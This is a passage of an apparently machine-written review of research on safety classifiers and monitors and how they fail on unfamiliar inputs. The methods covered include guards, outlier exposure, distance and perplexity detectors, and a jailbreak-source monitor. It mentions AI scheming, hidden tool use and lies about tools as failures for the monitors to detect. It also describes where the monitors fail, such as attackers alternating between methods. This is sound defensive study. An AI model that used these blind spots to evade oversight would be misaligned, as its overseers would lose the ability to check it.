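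*Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), a competition entry, describes a similar problem with step-by-step records of a model's work. A fine-tuned text classifier scored 0.834 on validation data but 0.448 on the competition's test data. The team replaced it with two simpler questions: whether the user's query was harmful and whether the record contained a refusal. Combining the answers with other language-model judgments gave an F1 score of 0.66. The team attributes some of the remaining errors to cases where the harm was in the body of the record, which neither question covers. The cause of the first classifier's drop is less clear because the test data differed in several ways.

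An unfamiliar form doesn't always cause failure. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) describes a classifier that starts from the directions separating harmful from harmless prompts in widely used languages and is then calibrated with a few examples in a less common language. On two safety benchmarks from outside its calibration data, its best version had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on harmful and on harmless prompts) of 93.3% and 90.2%.

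Here the language model apparently represents harm in similar ways across languages, so a few examples were enough to connect harmful inputs in the new language to those in the old one. The result doesn't show how the classifier would perform in a language with no examples, but it suggests that a new language may be a smaller change for the model than a switch from conversation to computer code.

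### Comparing the losses

The table gives one or two examples of each change. The first figure is the score on familiar or better-covered inputs, and the second is the score after the change. For the chatbots, the score is the percentage of harmful prompts that did not get a harmful response.

| Change | Evidence | Before | After | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New source, varied training data | One prompt-injection dataset in Fomin | 94.5 | 69.1 | 25.4 |
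| New source, one harmful training dataset | HarmBench with Llama-3.1-8B in *False Sense of Security* | 99.5 | 29.0 | 70.5 |
| Few training examples of this kind of harm | Chatbots in Kumar and colleagues | 83.5 | 70.3 | 13.2 |
| New behaviour, familiar prompts | Average of three test sets in Feng and colleagues | 90.8 | 56.6 | 34.2 |
| Unfamiliar form of request | Jailbreaks in Feng and colleagues | 90.8 | 46.3 | 44.5 |
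| Unfamiliar form, harm in the assistant's actions | Average for tools and code in Feng and colleagues | 90.8 | 1.1 | 89.7 |

The losses don't grow steadily with the size of the change. The loss from a new source can be almost zero (1.2 points for one of Fomin's datasets) or almost total, depending on what else is in the training data. So the first assumption to fail only sometimes causes the worst failure.

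### Could thresholds explain the order?

A rival explanation is that new sources mainly make the threshold unreliable, while the classifier still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring the Wrong Thing* that when inputs differ from the training data, probabilities and thresholds become unreliable before the ranking does. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), for example, a probe with a threshold set to block 1% of a general collection of instructions blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in a safety benchmark. The probe still ranked harmful prompts well, with an AUROC of 0.933.

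If we count assumptions about thresholds, the first to fail is probably the assumption that the false positive rate will stay at its promised level. This assumption is more about the harmless data than the training outliers, and it can fail even if no new kinds of harmful input appear.

But thresholds don't explain all of the failures on new sources. In David and Fomin's results for Llama without an added instruction, the AUROC was 0.983 for AdvBench and 0.809 for HarmBench, so the ranking was also worse for HarmBench. They caution that probes can have scores on slightly different scales when each is trained with a different dataset left out, which makes the exact figures less reliable than the changes between them.

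The narrow probes in *False Sense of Security* offer stronger evidence. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training data, they flagged a smaller share of HarmBench's harmful requests than of Dolly's harmless prompts. One Gemma probe flagged 10.2% of Dolly and none of HarmBench. A small change to the threshold would not make such a probe useful. It may have learned to treat questions as harmful and instructions as harmless, since that would roughly separate ForbiddenQuestions from Alpaca, but the paper doesn't test this.

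### Is HarmBench just difficult?

A classifier with suitable training can recognise HarmBench's requests, so they are not hard for all classifiers. Llama Guard 3, a released guard model, caught 97.4% of the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench combined while flagging 3.0% of harmless prompts. At the same false positive rate, Fomin's probe caught 63.9%. However, Llama Guard may have been trained on similar requests.

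Some of the loss comes from the design of the probe. When Fomin read the activations at the last token before the model's reply instead of at the end of the user's message, recall on HarmBench rose from 42.8% to 65.0%, but recall on LLMail fell from 71.4% to 29.1%. A developer would need examples from a new source to know which position works better for it, so they could not choose the position before seeing that source.

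A larger model helped only a little. Probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B caught 45.5% or 51.7% of HarmBench, depending on the layer.

### How certain is the order?

The case that coverage fails first on new sources is strongest for jailbreaks and hidden instructions. In the earlier comparison, removing a whole category of these from the training data was barely worse than removing one dataset, so most of the drop in performance came from the change of source. For plain harmful requests, removing the last related dataset mattered a great deal, so a new source is a small change only if something similar remains in training.

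The ranking of thin coverage is the least certain. Thin coverage ranks second because it involves a change in the mix of harms as well as a change of source, and every test prompt in Kumar and colleagues' comparison came from a new source. Its measured effect is smaller than several of the losses from new sources alone. A study that varied the number of examples for each kind of harm while keeping the source the same might find that rare harms from a familiar source cause little trouble, or that models fail on them even before the source changes.

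The remaining assumption, that future harm resembles past harm, has no fixed place in this order, because an attacker can choose which weakness to exploit and would reasonably start with the easiest.

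## Can more varied outliers, or a detector of unfamiliar inputs, improve transfer?

More varied training outliers and detectors of unfamiliar inputs both improve transfer, but neither makes it reliable. In Feng and colleagues' benchmark, training a guard on six other kinds of failure raised its average recall on an unseen kind from 31% to 52%. Adding two detectors to the original guard raised it only to 39%. Varied outliers require a source, though, and mislabelled ones can make a classifier worse at its ordinary task. Detectors need no examples of harm, but they may flag harmless inputs just because those inputs look unfamiliar.

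### Manufacturing outliers

Collecting outliers by hand is slow, so in 2022 and 2023 researchers tried to generate them. In *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning*, Xu, Ren and Jia (2022) gave GPT-3 the labels of a text classifier and had it continue the list. For an emotion classifier, it might add "curiosity" or "despair". They then removed synonyms of the existing labels and the name of the class they had held out for testing. A smaller model, GPT-J, wrote examples for each new label after seeing one real example from each known class, so that the new texts would match their style. This produced 100,000 outliers for each classifier.

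Many of these texts were not outliers. When Xu and colleagues checked a sample of generated news items by hand, 41% belonged to a new class and about half to a class the classifier already knew. With the original outlier exposure loss, such mistakes lowered accuracy on TREC-10, a small set of questions, from 96.6% to 71.3%, because the loss trained the classifier to give equal probabilities for questions it should have labelled.

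Xu and colleagues therefore used a more forgiving loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\;c(x')-c(x)\big)\big]$$

Here x is a normal text, x′ is a generated one, and c is the probability of the most likely label. If the classifier gives a normal text a confidence of 0.8 and a generated text 0.6, the second term is zero. If it gives the generated text 0.9 instead, the term is 0.1. Outlier exposure would keep lowering the 0.6 towards 1/K, even if the generated text belonged to a known class.

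With this loss, accuracy on the normal task fell by less than 0.2 points. The average AUROC over four datasets was 0.794, compared with 0.711 for ordinary training and 0.739 for the best earlier method. Training on real examples of the held-out class gave 0.880 with the new loss and 0.967 with the original one. Telling the generator the true name of the held-out class raised the score from 0.794 to only 0.806, so the shortfall came mostly from the quality of the generated texts, not from failing to guess the class. GPT-J is weak by current standards, and a newer model would probably make fewer mistakes.

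A developer could use the same method to train a guard, by asking a language model to list kinds of misuse that a safety policy omits and to write requests of each kind. If half of those requests were harmless, the guard would learn to block harmless requests. The method also can't produce examples of any kind of misuse that the language model doesn't list.

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers*, made outliers from normal training texts without a generator. They blanked out each text's most influential words, judged by the weight the network gave each word when summarising the text, until the text's activations lay further from the normal classes than those of the real training texts. For example, "A moving, beautifully acted film" might become "A ___, ___ acted film". During training, they filled the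 blanks with random words and taught the model to separate these texts from the K normal classes in its internal representation. They report better detection than earlier methods on several text benchmarks.

Outliers made this way keep the style of the normal data, which removes shortcuts such as formatting. However, deleting what makes a text normal adds nothing harmful. A request for a cake recipe with its key words blanked out is vague but not dangerous, so the method seems better suited to off-topic inputs than to harm. The feature-shifting method of Wang and colleagues, from the same year, extrapolates from real outliers instead, so it can shift towards harm. It also helps little when a new harm resembles none of the old ones.

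### Does variety itself help?

In theory, adding another kind of outlier never raises the upper bound on error, but the theorem doesn't cover kinds that are still missing. Feng and colleagues tested these missing kinds by comparing one guard trained on all six other failures with the union of six guards trained on one each. If the single guard does better, similarity between two failures can't alone explain why.

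The table shows recall at 1% false positives for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma guard. Every guard also had the benchmark's ordinary training data.

| Unseen failure | Original guard | Union of six guards | One guard trained on the six other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling replies | 82.7 | 90.7 | 88.5 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.8 | 58.2 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 68.6 | 61.2 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 58.4 | 81.6 |
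| Hidden use of tools | 2.8 | 23.5 | 40.7 |
| Lies about failed or missing tools | 0.6 | 28.4 | 30.7 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Mean | 31.3 | 47.0 | 51.8 |

Variety helped with scheming, where the single guard beat the union on all six models, by 5 to 34 points. This may be because several of the other failures also combine a polite reply with bad conduct, so a guard trained on them together learns not to rely on politeness. On hidden tool use, the single guard won by 15 to 17 points on the three Gemma models and by about one point on the smallest Qwen model, but lost on the two larger Qwen models. On jailbreaks, it lost on five of the six models, once by 20 points.

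Some of these losses probably occur because the union is allowed more false positives. Feng and colleagues conclude that variety helps with some failures but not reliably, which seems right.

Developers may find the comparison with the original guard more useful, since it matters little to them whether a gain comes from variety or similarity. Training on the six other failures raised average recall on the unseen one in all six models, by 11 to 21 points. Much of this gain came from related failures. For example, adding only the conversations with hidden tool use raised recall on lies about tools from 0.6% to 28.4%. Insecure code isn't closely related to any of the other failures, and the best model still caught only 10% of it.

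### Adding a detector of the unfamiliar

A detector of unfamiliar inputs needs no examples of harm. Feng and colleagues tried two main kinds of detector alongside their guards and fitted both to safe training conversations.

The first uses the Mahalanobis distance, as Bai and colleagues' detector did. This distance gives more weight to deviations from the average safe conversation in directions where safe conversations vary little. Here it is computed from the guard's own activations at the last token of the conversation.

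The second detector uses perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. Feng and colleagues trained a model to predict each token in safe conversations. A token to which the model assigned probability p has a perplexity of 1/p, and the detector averages this over the conversation. Suppose that ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 4 and unusual ones 12. A 200-token conversation in which half the tokens are gushing praise averages 8. If only five tokens reveal a lie about a tool, the average is 4.2, barely above normal. So perplexity helped with sycophancy but not with deception about tools.

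The combined score is a weighted sum:

$$S(x)=S_{\text{guard}}(x)+\lambda\,S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that didn't reduce recall on familiar harm, so they needed no examples of the unseen failures. Suppose λ is 0.05 and the threshold is 5. A conversation with a guard score of −1 and a distance of 60 gets a total of 2 and passes. With a distance of 130, it gets 5.5 and the system flags it, although the guard alone classified it as safe.

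Adding both detectors to the 9-billion-parameter Gemma guard raised its average recall from 38.8% to 45.7%. Those averages include familiar harm, where recall barely changed. On the seven unseen failures alone, average recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. Recall improved most on jailbreaks, from 46.3% to 70.0%, and rose from 37.1% to 51.4% on scheming.

The detectors did slightly better than the six extra kinds of training data on jailbreaks, sycophancy and controlling replies, but much worse on scheming and deception about tools. On average, the extra training data did better for all six models. Feng and colleagues didn't test the two remedies together, though a developer could use both.

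The gain from adding detectors depends on the guard model, the false-positive limit and the activations used. For the largest Gemma guard, adding both detectors raised average recall by only 0.4 points, compared with 5 to 8 points for the other five models. At a stricter limit of 0.5% false positives, the detectors added about 2 points at most to the 9-billion-parameter guard. At a looser limit of 2%, the Mahalanobis detector alone added 12 points. Five alternative choices of activations, such as averaging over all tokens or using the pretrained model, added less than 2 points each. Feng and colleagues compared these alternatives on the unseen failures, so their chosen version may look slightly better than it would on new failures.

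They also point out that a small guard with detectors can match a much larger guard without them. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen guard with both detectors averaged 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for the 32-billion-parameter guard alone. Most of the smaller guard's advantage came from scheming, where the larger guard did unusually badly (24.8% against 43.3%), and the smaller guard was 12 points worse on controlling replies. Among the Gemma models, the smallest guard with both detectors averaged 34.8%, well below the 40.4% of the largest guard alone. Adding detectors takes little compute, but it is not a general substitute for using a larger model.

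The main drawback is that these methods can flag harmless inputs that look new. The Mahalanobis combination flagged 98.4% of the harmless Swahili conversations but only 1.8% of the conversations with insecure code, an unfamiliar danger. Perplexity flagged 10.9% of the Swahili conversations and raised average recall by 4.3 points. Asking an instruction-tuned model how certain it was about a conversation flagged 1.1% of the Swahili conversations and raised average recall by 2.4 points.

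Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's reference data cut its false alarms to 7.6% and left its recall on the benchmark's failures unchanged. Even among tens of thousands of examples, 20 can matter if they lie far from the rest. Suppose that 50,000 safe conversations have a variance of 1 in some direction, and that Swahili lies 100 units away in that direction. Twenty Swahili examples raise the variance to about 1 + 20 × 100²/50,000 = 5, so the Mahalanobis distance to Swahili falls from 100 to 100/√5 ≈ 45.

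The same calculation would also move harmful Swahili closer to the safe conversations. The system would then depend on the guard to recognise harm in a language it wasn't trained on. Feng and colleagues didn't test harmful Swahili, so we don't know how much the fix reduces protection. The 7.6% is also still far above the 1% that the threshold allows on familiar conversations.

### Training on safe text alone

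A more radical approach does without harmful examples altogether. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Typical*, model only safe prompts and treat anything unlike them as a potential threat. Three sentence encoders turn each prompt into vectors. Around each safe reference prompt, the method draws a ball that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the reference prompts. Around each test prompt, it draws a ball that reaches the k-th nearest neighbour among the test prompts. It then computes four features of a test prompt for each encoder:

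- precision, which is 1 if the prompt falls inside any reference ball and 0 otherwise;
- density, which counts how many reference balls contain the prompt and scales the result;
- recall, which here means the share of reference prompts inside the test prompt's own ball;
- coverage, which is 1 if that ball contains at least one reference prompt and 0 otherwise.

Finally, a statistical model of the values that safe prompts normally produce scores how unusual the twelve numbers are.

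If the test prompts and the reference prompts come from the same distribution, the expected recall is k/n, where n is the number of test prompts. With k = 5 and 1,000 test prompts, each ball should hold about 0.5% of the reference prompts, or 100 out of 20,000. If the test prompts are instead 1,000 abusive tweets, they lie close to each other, so their balls are small and may contain no reference prompts.

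Ganguly and colleagues report results on 18 benchmarks, mostly as FPR95, which they define as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones. The figures don't fit that definition. One benchmark, OR-Bench, had 600 harmful and 1,500 safe test prompts, but nearly all its values are multiples of 1/600, and most are not multiples of 1/1,500. Another test, with 46 jailbreaks and 250 safe prompts, has a value of 4.35%, which is 2 in 46. The figures therefore seem to be the share of harmful prompts that the detector missed when it flagged 5% of safe ones.

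On this reading, the method does very well on abusive language. Its better version missed 2.0% of the offensive tweets in OffensEval, while the Perspective API, a commercial toxicity filter, missed 51.7%. The two performed about equally on online comments.

The results for harmful requests are much weaker. Even with the better version for each dataset, the method missed 16% of AdvBench and 59% of HarmBench. On four of six collections of such requests, at least one existing guard or moderation service ranked prompts better than the method did. For example, its AUROC was 0.81 against 0.89 on HarmBench, and 0.68 against 0.84 on XSTest. We should expect this if the method detects unfamiliarity, because harmful requests, unlike abusive tweets, often look just like ordinary instructions to a chatbot.

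Performance in ordinary use may be worse still, because two of the detector's four features, recall and coverage, depend on the other prompts in the test batch. On four benchmarks, the detector missed 0.1% to 1.6% of harmful prompts with all four features, but 21% to 35% with only precision and density, which are computed separately for each prompt.

If a single harmful prompt arrives among ordinary traffic, the other prompts in its batch are safe and come from the same distribution as the reference prompts. The expected share inside its ball is then k/n again, however strange the prompt is, so the features that contributed most in the tests would provide very little information about it. They could still help against many similar attacks at once. In a speed test, the method added 1.5% to 6% to the time a small language model took to generate text, but that test didn't measure accuracy.

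### Why the language results disagree

Ganguly and colleagues report that their detector, trained only on safe English text, works equally well in more than 14 languages. Its AUROC was between 0.977 and 0.982 in all 14 languages of one benchmark of toxic prompts. This seems to contradict the Swahili result, in which a detector of unfamiliar inputs flagged almost everything.

However, the two tests measure different things. Ganguly and colleagues compare harmful prompts in each language with a common pool of safe text, and describe no harmless test prompts for each language. A detector that flagged every Japanese prompt would do very well on the Japanese part of that test, but it would also block every harmless Japanese prompt. Feng and colleagues tested the kind of harmless prompts missing from that test, so one detector could in principle produce both results.

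A more favourable explanation is that multilingual sentence encoders are built to give translations similar vectors, so a harmless question in Japanese may not score as unusual. The detector's score for English was about the same as for other languages, which fits this explanation, though English toxicity might be easy to detect for other reasons. The guard in Feng and colleagues' test had learned to separate safe from unsafe conversations in English, and nothing in that training made it represent translations similarly. The representation may therefore matter more than the distance measure. Testing both detectors on harmless prompts in each language would settle the question and take little work.

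The same problem affects the near-perfect results in specialised fields. The detector reached an AUROC above 0.99 on prompts that broke rules about computer code or human resources, but the safe prompts were general instructions, so it may have recognised the subject rather than the violation. Ganguly and colleagues found that when mathematics problems were the normal data, nearly all methods separated them from cooking or philosophy, so a difference in subject can be enough. On WildGuardMix, they took the safe prompts from their own collection and counted every adversarial prompt as harmful, including those labelled harmless in the dataset, so flagging a harmless prompt for its odd style improved the score.

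When they removed the difference in source by using preferred responses from HH-RLHF as safe data and rejected responses as harmful data, no method did significantly better than chance. They blame the toxic language in many of the preferred responses. But Kumar and colleagues found that 87% of the rejected responses were safe, which offers another explanation, since no detector can separate two sets that are both mostly safe. The test is weak evidence about detecting harm, but it confirms that detectors of unfamiliar inputs depend on a visible difference between the two sets.

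A detector trained on safe text also needs representative training data, but the data must represent future harmless use rather than future harm. Developers can probably meet this requirement more easily, because ordinary traffic is plentiful and they can check what the detector flags. But the detector would wrongly flag harmless prompts from unusual users until the reference data included prompts like theirs.

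### Noticing a new attack after release

Developers can update a deployed system from its traffic, as in the Swahili example, but attackers can also switch to a technique that the developers have never seen. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, October 2026) addresses this second case. Its method tests whether a stream of attack prompts could have come from any known source, where a source is one attack method applied to one model. It does not judge whether a single prompt is harmful.

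For each known source k, they measure a prompt's Mahalanobis distance from that source and compare it with the distances of $n_k$ calibration prompts. This gives a conformal p-value:

$$p_k(x)=\frac{1+\#\{\text{calibration prompts at least as far from source } k \text{ as } x\}}{n_k+1}$$

If four of 99 calibration prompts are at least as far away as the new prompt, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.05, and the evidence against the source is −log 0.05 ≈ 3.0. If 49 are at least as far away, the evidence is only 0.69. The evidence averages about 1 for prompts that come from the source.

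The detector, Persist-3, averages the evidence against each known source over the last ten prompts and keeps the smallest average. It raises an alarm when this average exceeds a threshold τ three times in a row. For example, with τ set to 2 and two known sources, averages of 1 and 4 raise no alarm, because the stream fits the first source. Averages of 3 and 4 three times in a row do raise one, because the stream fits neither source. The alarm should therefore usually stay silent when attackers switch from one known method to another.

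Qian and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms. For a stream from a known source, the probability of an alarm at any given moment is at most

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{22\,(\tau-\mu)^2}{b^2}\Big)$$

approximately, where μ is the average evidence against the true source and b = log(n + 1) for n calibration prompts. With 99 calibration prompts, the limit is about 36% if τ exceeds μ by 1, and 1.6% if it exceeds μ by 2. It applies to one moment, so the chance of a false alarm somewhere in a long stream may be higher.

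They also prove that the detector will catch a new source if the average evidence against each known source exceeds τ and the window is long enough. Suppose there are ten known sources with 99 calibration prompts each, and the smallest margin over τ is 1. Guaranteeing a 95% chance of detection would then take a window of about 68 prompts, far more than the ten that Persist-3 uses. If an attack resembles even one known source, it may have no positive margin, and then the guarantee doesn't apply.

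Both results assume that prompts within a stretch of the stream are independent draws from one source. Persist-3 also needs 12 prompts from the new source before the old one stops affecting its decision. An attacker who alternates quickly between methods breaks these conditions, which makes detection less reliable but doesn't eliminate it.

In experiments with eleven attack methods and four chatbots, Persist-3 detected 46% of the switches to an unseen source within 500 prompts. A version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 65%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known source. Attacks close to a known source were the hardest to detect, as the theory predicts, and the correlation between separation and detection was 0.98. A missed switch is less serious if the existing guard handles such attacks well, but similar activations don't guarantee that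 it will.

Qian and colleagues then added the monitor to two existing jailbreak defences. After an alarm, the system sent every later prompt in the stream for stricter review. This raised the share of successful attacks intercepted from 39.7% to between 47.1% and 49.7% for one defence, and from 30.4% to between 37.4% and 40.0% for the other. For every 100 extra prompts sent for review, the system intercepted only five to eight more successful attacks. These figures assume that review always prevents the harmful response.

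The streams in these experiments contained only attack prompts. In a real service, most prompts are harmless and resemble none of the known attacks, so they could also trigger the alarm. A developer would first have to separate suspicious prompts from the rest, and an existing filter is most likely to miss new kinds of attack. The method therefore seems best suited to monitoring a single suspicious account or a set of prompts that other safeguards have already flagged.
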